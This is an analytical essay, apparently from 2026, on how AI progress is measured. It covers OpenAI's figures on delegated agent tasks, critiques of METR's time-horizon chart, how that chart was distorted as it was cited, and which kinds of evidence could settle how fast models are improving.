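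Reviewers are under strain at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the rest, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other developers' before such agents were in use, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

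The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to change AI research much as it has changed programming. In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude does, he points out that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. He calls this a default expectation, not a certainty. The formula above supports his prediction as long as the remaining work stays slow. If AI also learned to review code and choose what to build, the limit on the overall speedup would rise.

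### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents finish real tasks. Its staff give research work to coding agents throughout the day, and the company estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results from OpenAI's report of 18 November.

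| Estimated human time | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what the same company's models achieve on METR's tasks, where GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week. But these rates at least doubled in seven months.

Benchmark designers write the scoring rule before the model starts, but OpenAI had to judge success on real work afterwards. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts completed work into successes and failures, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

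Leaving unclear cases out of a success rate can change it substantially. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. An AI judge may also share the weaknesses of the agent it is judging and accept work that an expert would reject.

Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks completed with human help. According to OpenAI's September report, a researcher had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the success rate by more than half. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and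 serving models. The summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) says that agents "fail 75%" of the coding tasks, but some of that 75% may well have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

### How delegation changes the success rate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. Success rates range from 25% to 79% between types of work, so a change in what researchers delegate could by itself change the overall success rate substantially.

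Better delegation alone could produce OpenAI's two figures. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improve at either. If the share of researchers' delegated tasks that are clearly specified rises from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

The bias can also run the other way, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, making the success rate rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating more high-level and long tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this shift, but not for tasks of the same length becoming vaguer or more difficult. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Still, a doubling in seven months is more likely if agents improved than if they didn't, and what is known about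 the models released in that period suggests they did.

Other figures in the reports show how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents achieve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some of that increase came from more expensive models. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power to run them.

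OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, though, and METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

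In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because that rate measures how often agents do what researchers ask without direction, not which tasks they can do with it.

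### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these records, and similar data Google had published on its own use of AI, to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimated the task length at which each company's agents succeed 80% of the time and compared it with the 80% horizon that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027*, written before any such data existed, was off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

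Naam also compared the companies' figures with the horizon that benchmarks implied for the best model available on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

If the gap were a constant factor of 33, real work would be about five doublings behind the benchmarks (log₂(33) = 5.04). At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of 18 months. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

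Part of the gap is to be expected. METR itself says, in a passage Witkin quotes against it, that among other differences from real work, few of its tasks penalize mistakes and few require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. An agent at OpenAI can waste an expensive training run, and it has to work from whatever instructions a busy researcher typed. But a factor of 33 is large enough to raise the question of how much of it comes from the comparison itself, and Naam lists three objections that readers have raised.

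#### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a bridge

Naam had no METR measurement for many of the models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. The two measures agree well but not perfectly, and the conversion extends beyond the range in which METR could measure horizons reliably.

An error here would have to be very large to explain the result. At about 5 points on the index per doubling of the horizon, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 25 points, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

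METR's November update also allows an estimate without the index. At the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, it implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours for recent models. That is 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure for matched models. But his 26.7 hours is about three times too long by this measure, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high.

#### Differences between companies

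Anthropic has not published comparable data, and its models may do better at real work than OpenAI's or Google's. METR's assessment of Anthropic is about how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle whether they do.

To close a gap of five doublings, Anthropic would have to be about 18 months ahead. On public scores, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 5 points on the ECI, or about one doubling. Unreleased models might be further ahead. A reader commenting on an article by Benjamin Todd noted that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in only 2.2 months. Even that is a gain of less than four months, or again about one doubling.

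OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons are also close to each other, so the gap is less likely to reflect something specific to one company. Anthropic's lead could reduce Naam's factor for its own models by two or perhaps four, but not remove it.

#### Impossible tasks

The most serious objection is that real work includes impossible tasks. Benchmark designers try to remove these, but researchers at work don't know in advance which of their requests are impossible because, say, the data is missing or the idea can't work. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of them, and any real agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is zero or close to it.

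OpenAI's four published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical task lengths for the two bands, METR's logistic curve drawn through the October percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, not far from the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The table repeats the calculation assuming that some share of the tasks was impossible, the same share in both months and at both lengths, and shows the horizons for the possible tasks.

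| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time of the 80% horizon since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes | 4 months |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be nearly five times as long as if none were, and METR's 7 to 10 hours would be only 5 to 8 times as long as that horizon. The true share is unknown. OpenAI's classifier may already have set some impossible tasks aside as uncertain, and 30% seems high for people who know their field. The 80% figures also depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two bands, so they are only illustrative.

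Differences in how time is measured may explain much of the remaining gap. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled newcomer, and it found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time needed by a researcher who knows the company's code, a two-hour task there could be a ten-hour task or longer on METR's scale. Naam's factor of 33 would then fall to between about 2 and 7, before any allowance for impossible tasks.

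None of this makes the agents more useful to the people at OpenAI. When a researcher there hands over a job of two to four hours, the agent still finishes it without help less than half the time. Naam is right that nobody should use METR's graph to predict that experience. But the factor of 33 also reflects how researchers write requests and whose hours the companies count, so it doesn't show that models are 33 times less capable than METR measured.

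His claim that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts has weaker support. It relies on the 80% horizon, the figure most sensitive to impossible tasks. If no tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon took 19 months to double, but the 50% horizon, calculated from the same four percentages, took five. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon doubled in six months and the 50% horizon in about four, close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update.

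## How one study spreads through public debate

Most people who hear about a result like METR's or Naam's never read the original. They get it from an article, a speech or another paper, whose author may also have got it second-hand. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, showed how a field of medicine came in this way to accept a claim, although much of the evidence was against it. METR's chart has much better evidence behind it, but people have repeated it with some of the same errors.

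### A claim about a muscle disease

Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in muscle fibres and injures them in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this claim and 675 citations supporting their statements, mapped which papers cited which, and checked which had data of their own. He found three kinds of distortion.

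Citation bias is the neglect of papers that contradict a claim. Ten papers had data directly relevant to the claim in this case, and six of them weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received about two each. Three of the contrary papers had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

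Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that have no data on it. A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to the next. If ten new papers each cite a review that cites four studies, they add 40 paths to the same four studies but no new data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, while supportive citation paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. One review article lay on 63% of all the paths.

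Invention includes several ways of creating a fact by citation alone. One paper stated that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Other citations reversed a paper's meaning. One study had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

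To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who cited supportive data also cited the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, alongside the supportive ones. Greenberg tested how a single claim spread, not whether it was true, and that claim may be an extreme case. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found a much milder bias, in which papers that reported harm from the chemical were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a pattern close to Greenberg's in the literature on a type of lung surgery, where authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily and a paper questioning it was cited only twice.

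### METR's paper and METR's announcement

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* forecasts in its abstract that AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, provided that the trend continues and the results generalise to real software work. The trend is in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The main text predicts that this length will reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

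METR was the first to change the wording. Its announcement of 19 March 2025, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, opens with a summary predicting that in under five years, agents will be able to do "a large fraction" of software tasks that take days or weeks. The abstract said "many" tasks and included the condition about real software work, which the summary omits. The announcement's conclusion goes further, predicting that systems will carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend continues. It doesn't mention software or the 50% success rate.

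The rest of the announcement is more cautious than either passage. Readers who stopped at the summary would not have learned that the best models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes, or that they could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

*METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (West, 2025), a version of the summary posted on a forum by one of the paper's two lead authors, has "under a decade" where the other version has "under five years". The paper uses the longer period in a caption that allows for a tenfold error in every measurement. At one doubling every seven months, going from 50-minute tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week would take a little over three years, and a tenfold error would add almost two more. So five years is about right for week-long tasks if the measurements are right, and a decade leaves room for large errors.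 Quoting either figure without that explanation misrepresents how sure METR was.

### What *AI 2027* added

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's trend to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the coding of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. The forecast started from METR's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jurkovic's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, or 250 hours, which is ten doublings away.

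The date then depends on assumptions that are not in METR's paper. The next table shows how long ten doublings take from March 2025, without the model's smaller adjustments.

| Assumption | Time for ten doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run rate, one doubling every 7 months | 70 months | January 2031 |
| The forecast's central estimate, 4.5 months | 45 months | December 2028 |
| 4.5 months at first, with each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | August 2027 |

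Lifland and Jurkovic stated these choices openly. They put the probability that doubling times would get shorter at 40% to 45%. After allowing for factors outside the model, Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In May 2025 Lifland revised this model, and the median he got from it moved from 2027 to 2029. In December they added that a programming error had shifted the median of their other model by about nine months, and that the whole forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

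This is careful use of someone else's result, because a reader can tell METR's data from the forecasters' judgment. It becomes an error only when someone cites the 2027 date as METR's finding. In any case, the forecasters had mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its chart.

### A "Moore's law" for AI agents

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Supporters of METR's chart soon compared it to this trend. By July 2025 a popular social media account had told its followers that METR had found a "Moore's Law for AI agents", that other domains were improving at similar rates, and that progress was speeding up. In *Jolting hypothesis confirmed*, Orban (2025) quoted the post as proof of his own theory of accelerating progress and wrote that the doubling time had dropped from seven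 months to four.

The post left out METR's findings that horizons were much shorter for visual computer use and that progress was much slower in self-driving. Later measurements showed faster growth, so Orban was largely right about the rate. But in July 2025 the evidence for a speed-up came from too few models to confirm a hypothesis, and calling it confirmed is close to what Greenberg meant by invention.

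AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an illustrated explanation of the chart, opens by claiming that agents can do coding tasks that take people over fourteen hours. The opening doesn't mention that the models succeed on such tasks about half the time.

*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), The Star's version of a New York Times article, also begins with Moore. The comparison makes METR's trend look more settled than it is. Moore's pattern lasted for more than 50 years, though he lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975, and it concerned something people can count. METR had seven years of data, and its horizons depend on the choice of tasks.

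The Star's article describes the trend as growth in the length of tasks that agents could complete "reliably", but METR's main measure requires only a 50% success rate. The mistake hardly affects the rate of progress, because the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew about as fast. But it makes the tasks that agents can complete reliably sound about five times longer. The Star also reports the claim that the chart is "holding up the global stock market" and calls this perhaps only a slight exaggeration, but it gives no evidence that investors would have spent less without the chart.

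In other ways the article is a good account. It explains that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. It also quotes Witkin's verdict that the study is close to useless.

### Investors

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and extends METR's seven-month doubling forward. By that projection, agents should work "reliably" on tasks that take human experts a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

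The essay starts from the premise that agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. METR had just put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, so Sequoia may have had a higher success rate in mind, but it doesn't give one. It also doesn't mention that METR tested software tasks, though the essay's main example is an agent that spends 31 minutes finding a candidate for a marketing job.

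The long extrapolation is a bigger problem than the missing caveats. A century of work is about 200,000 hours, and the longest task in METR's suite took about 30. The forecast for 2037 therefore extends the trend to tasks almost 7,000 times as long as any METR had used, or 12.7 doublings. In a note published the same month, METR warned that speculating about horizons of even months or years is risky.

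Other writers then gave Sequoia's essay more authority than it had claimed. The essay had described its writers as investors offering a functional definition, not a technical one. Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, called it a "white paper". The blog post *AGI is here* (2026) introduced the seven-month doubling as Sequoia's "bold prediction" and in the next sentence described it as METR's data, "not speculation". It then listed the dates up to 2037 in a table. The doubling time is data, but the dates are an extrapolation, and a reader could easily take "not speculation" to cover both.

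### Bengio and Sanders

People who want to slow AI down or make it safer cite the same chart. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended it in an interview on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He correctly explained that METR times human engineers on software tasks. He also called himself "fairly agnostic" about dates and pointed out that progress could slow down or speed up.

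Bengio's summary of the results was less accurate. He took the chart to mean that AI could "plan half an hour ahead", like a child, and would reach human level in about five years if the curve continued. METR doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans, and its chart doesn't mark a human level. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years, so half an hour would become 190 hours, a little more than a working month. METR's estimate for the best model at the time was about five hours, which would grow to about a working year. It is unclear whether Bengio meant either of these by "human level".

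Headlines remove more. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) introduces a video in which Bengio describes a range of possibilities, from AI doing most human tasks within five years to much slower progress. The headline has only the fast end of the range, followed by "Yoshua Bengio's Warning Will Shock You". (The page doesn't mention METR, so this is a separate case and not a later copy of the podcast.)

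Senator Bernie Sanders gave the shortest version of the finding. On 25 February 2026 he told the US Senate that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every seven months (Congressional Record, 2026). He didn't mention the focus on software, the success rate, or that task length is measured by how long people take, so his listeners could easily have thought that AI systems were running for twice as long every seven months. He then argued for a ban on new data centres, mainly because of jobs, the concentration of wealth and the danger of losing control of AI. The METR figure took up one sentence of a long speech, and most of his argument didn't depend on it.

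The seven-month figure was also out of date, and using it weakened his case. A month earlier, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. Sequoia and AI Digest used the old figure too. People sometimes repeat the first version of a result they heard rather than exaggerate it.

The table compares how six of these texts describe METR's measurement. For METR's announcement and AI Digest, it covers only the opening summary.

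| Source | Kind of task | Success rate | Length in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's announcement | software | not given | yes |
| AI Digest | coding | not given | yes |
| The Star | programming and AI research | "reliably" | yes |
| Sequoia Capital | not given | "reliably" | yes |
| Bengio, in The Singju Post | software engineering | not given | yes |
| Sanders, in the Congressional Record | not given | not given | no |

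All six leave out the 50% success rate, and two replace it with a much stronger word. Most keep the human time, perhaps because a length in hours makes no sense without it.

### Accurate versions and corrections

Lack of space is a poor excuse for these omissions. Cotra explained in one sentence that Claude Opus 4.5 "could succeed around half the time" at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. In May 2025, Ho told readers that the horizons may not represent most tasks in the economy, and pointed them to the reliability figures in what he called the graph's fine print.

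METR has tried repeatedly to correct misreadings of its chart. Its January 2026 note lists eleven limitations, followed by the conclusions its author still stands by. In April, two of its staff explained the chart on the business podcast Odd Lots, in an episode titled *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first insight listed in the episode's summary is the difference between how long a task takes a human and how long the model runs. The journalist Derek Thompson published a list of myths about the chart after talking to METR employees. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, had told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

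The corrections reached only some writers. The New York Times reporter spent an afternoon at METR's office three months after the note and still wrote "reliably". AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a short digest of the MIT Technology Review article, warns about misreadings but wrongly describes the graph as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve.

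A teaching page, *METR Task Horizon Growth*, overstates the time horizons of three models by a factor of about 60. It lists GPT-2 at 2.4 minutes, GPT-4 at 5.4 hours and GPT-5 at 137 hours, while METR's figures were about 2 seconds, 5.4 minutes and 137 minutes. The error apparently came from reading seconds as minutes. Because all three numbers are too large by the same factor, the page still correctly reports growth of about 3,400 times, but a student who used it to work out what GPT-5 could do would be badly misled.

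Witkin takes the chart's popularity as a warning of how easily flawed research can win over even experts when it lends "a sheen of rigor" to something they already believe. Popularity alone can't show that, since sound results also spread when people like them. Still, because people spread results they like, the number of experts who cite the chart is weak evidence of how many have checked it.

### Sceptical claims lose their caveats too

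METR also ran a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools on projects they knew well. METR's summary, "AI makes them slower", refers only to these developers. According to The Star, sceptics seized on the trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype, although it didn't test other programmers, unfamiliar projects or later tools. Sequoia similarly went beyond the evidence when it applied a trend in software to work in general.

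The correction to this claim also left out caveats. The Star reports that METR later estimated that the real effect was probably a speedup of about 20%. That figure is close to the follow-up's result for developers from the first trial, but that result's margin of error included a slowdown, and METR considered the data too unreliable for a firm estimate.

The Stanford HAI survey's mistaken claim that 42% of GSM8K is invalid also helps sceptics. No study found this, so anyone who cites the survey for that number repeats the mistake.

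### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. This became one of the best-known claims about the new model.

Eric Martínez re-examined the result in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, but its percentile also depends on which test-takers it is compared with. The 90% figure seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and repeat takers tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated the percentile for the same score in other groups.

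| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the relevant comparison for anyone who took "top 10%" to mean better than nine in ten lawyers. There, GPT-4 is slightly below the middle overall and far below it on essays. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the essays were marked.

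The correction showed that the claim about how GPT-4 compared with people was badly inflated, but the result remained good evidence of rapid progress on exam questions between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The improvement from 213 to 298 doesn't depend on the comparison group. A score of 298 is also still a pass in every state that uses this exam, provided the essay marks are roughly right. However, the exam didn't test whether a model could do a lawyer's job.

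### Why repetition is not new evidence

Suppose a study's result is twice as likely under hypothesis H1 as under its rival, H2. A reader who began at even odds should move to 2:1, or 67% confidence in H1. If the reader instead counts ten articles about the study as ten independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 2¹⁰:1, or 1,024:1, and the reader is 99.9% sure of H1 because of one modest result.

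The correct calculation separates the study's result E from the articles A:

P(E, A | H1) / P(E, A | H2) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(A | E, H1) / P(A | E, H2)]

The first factor on the right is the study's ratio of 2. The second is how many times more likely these articles were to appear under H1 than under H2, given the study's published result. If journalists would have written the same articles either way, because all they knew was the study, this factor is 1 and the total stays at 2, however many articles there are.

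Articles can still help someone who hasn't seen the study learn what it found. If ten articles report that METR found a seven-month doubling, readers can be more confident that METR did find this, especially if the reporters checked separately. But even complete certainty about what the study found doesn't make the study stronger evidence of rapid progress. An article adds to that evidence only if it includes something new, such as the reporter's own test or an expert's knowledge of unpublished results.

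Citation bias adds another error to double counting. As an illustration, suppose that each of Greenberg's ten papers is independent and doubles the odds in favour of the side it supports. The four supportive papers multiply the odds by 16 and the six contrary ones divide them by 64, so a reader who starts at even odds should end at 1:4, or 20%. A reader who follows only the popular citations sees just the four supportive papers and ends at 16:1, or 94%. If two of those four report the same data, this reader should reach only 8:1, even without seeing the contrary papers.

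Many technical papers about METR's chart also use its data. Ord proposed a new explanation for METR's success rates, and Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models with different statistics. Such work is more useful than a news article because it can find mistakes in the analysis, and a result that holds up deserves more trust. But if METR's tasks are unusually easy for models, every reanalysis will be wrong in the same direction. METR's own updates overlap too. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite, 155 came from the original 170, so the new suite was only a partly independent test of the old trend.

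### Tracing a claim to its data

Most of the errors above are easy to find by going back to the original text. A short check has five steps.

1. Write the claim as one full sentence, including what someone measured, in what unit, on which tasks or people, and over what period. "AI doubles every seven months" can't be checked until it says what doubles.
2. Follow the citations back to the text that reports the measurement. *Micropublications*, a proposal for linking scientific statements to their evidence, has a good question to ask at each stop: "on what grounds is this statement made?" If the answer is only another citation, keep going.
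3. Compare the claim with that text, and list what has dropped out and what someone has added. For METR's chart the usual losses are the software tasks, the 50% success rate and the human time, and the usual addition is a forecast.
4. Group the sources by the data they use, and count each set of data once. Shared mistakes help here. Two reports on METR's November 2026 update both gave the original doubling time as four months instead of seven, which suggests that one copied the other or that both used the same source.
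5. Search for what came later, including corrections, contrary results and newer estimates. Martínez's paper appeared about a year after the claim about the bar exam, so nobody could have found it by following citations backwards.

The blog post *AGI is here* includes a table in which agents reliably handle a century of work by 2037. The table comes from Sequoia Capital, which cites METR for the seven-month doubling. METR's paper does report that doubling, but for software tasks of up to about 30 hours and a success rate of 50%, and it forecasts only as far as tasks that take a month. Sequoia extrapolated the rest of the table and added the word "reliably". METR's faster estimates from January and November 2026 would bring all the dates forward, but they provide no more evidence than the original paper did about tasks that take a person a century.

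## Evidence that could settle the question

A new result helps settle how fast models are improving only if fast and slow progress would lead to different results. For software tasks, fast progress here means that METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and slow progress means that they go back to doubling every seven months. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the best horizon a year later would be about 400 hours if progress is fast and about 130 hours if it is slow.

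Even that difference takes time to measure. Suppose METR's estimates for the two models have independent errors, each with a margin of a factor of 2. Tenfold growth over the year would then be about 12 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. After six months, growth at exactly the fast rate would be only about twice as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow.

### Private tests with new human timings

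Almost every analysis of time horizons uses METR's tasks, so a fault in those tasks affects them all. An independent team could write its own tasks, time its own testers, keep everything private, and run the best models from 2026 and 2027. If progress on software is generally fast, the newer model's horizon should be about ten times as long as the older one's, even if both are shorter than on METR's tasks. If it is only three times as long, that would suggest METR's tasks are too close to what companies train for.

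The tasks also have to be hard enough. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. To distinguish a time horizon of 130 hours from one of 400, a suite needs many tasks in that range and some well above it. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, paying one person to attempt a 400-hour task costs $20,000. Thirty such tasks with three successful attempts each would cost $1.8 million, or twice that if half the attempts fail.

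Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker warned that it will eventually become difficult to build and check long enough tasks between evaluations. A 400-hour task takes a person ten working weeks, and at the fast rate the best horizon grows by more than half in that time. A team that only wants to measure the growth rate could estimate task lengths instead of timing people, provided its errors are about equally large at every length.

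### Problems nobody has solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI applies this principle in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. One problem is to build a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is easy to check, though very hard to find. Epoch AI sells the checking programs to anyone, so independent teams can run the test. In August 2026, an author at Understanding AI wrote in a reply that AI had solved three of 50 problems, mostly the less interesting ones.

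Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. A model could have read such a forgotten solution. Famous problems are much less likely to have forgotten solutions, because many experts would know of them.

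*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the best-known count of solved famous problems, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

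Human progress alone would have produced a far lower count. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate that half remain unproved after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve one problem in a list of 100 about every 17 months. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but even the record year in djbinder's data amounts to only two problems every six months. The count is therefore overwhelming evidence that AI has become much more capable at mathematical research.

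The count is weaker evidence about whether progress will continue at this pace. The list was a backlog, and a model that becomes able to solve a third of it can do so within weeks. If models then stopped improving, the number of new solutions would soon fall to almost zero. If they keep improving, they should solve some of the remaining 68, though perhaps more slowly, because the easier problems were probably solved first. The count also depends on spending, since a company that spends ten times as much on famous problems will solve more of them with the same model.

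A list of successes also leaves out the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier announcement reported a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems a company chooses and how much computing power it uses.

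OpenAI could measure progress by giving each new model the same problems and the same budget. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, a run of 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. But later models may train on the published proofs, so only the unsolved problems would be safe from leaks.

The choice of list also matters. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead of by mentions, using pairwise comparisons made by language models. Its October edition marks 243 of the 500 as open with some special cases solved, so a count of solved problems would be far higher if it included partial solutions.

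Mathematics will also run short of good test problems. Tao (2026), a prominent mathematician, compares the shortage to a lack of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent new open problems, such as finding a very remote digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach us very little.

This evidence tells us little about law, management or even ordinary programming, because a mathematical problem comes with a complete statement and a program can often check the proof. Failed attempts also do no harm, so a model can transform mathematics with a 9% success rate that would make a legal assistant useless. AI's success in mathematics can't mainly be explained by skill at searching for counterexamples, since they would then make up most of its results. djbinder found that they were a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results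 over the past decade.

### Forecasts registered in advance

A forecast with a date and a number takes almost no effort to make, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that the best time horizon will exceed 250 hours in November 2027, and another gives 15%. If it does, the first forecaster will have given the actual result four times the probability that the second did, and if it doesn't, the second will have given it about twice the probability that the first did.

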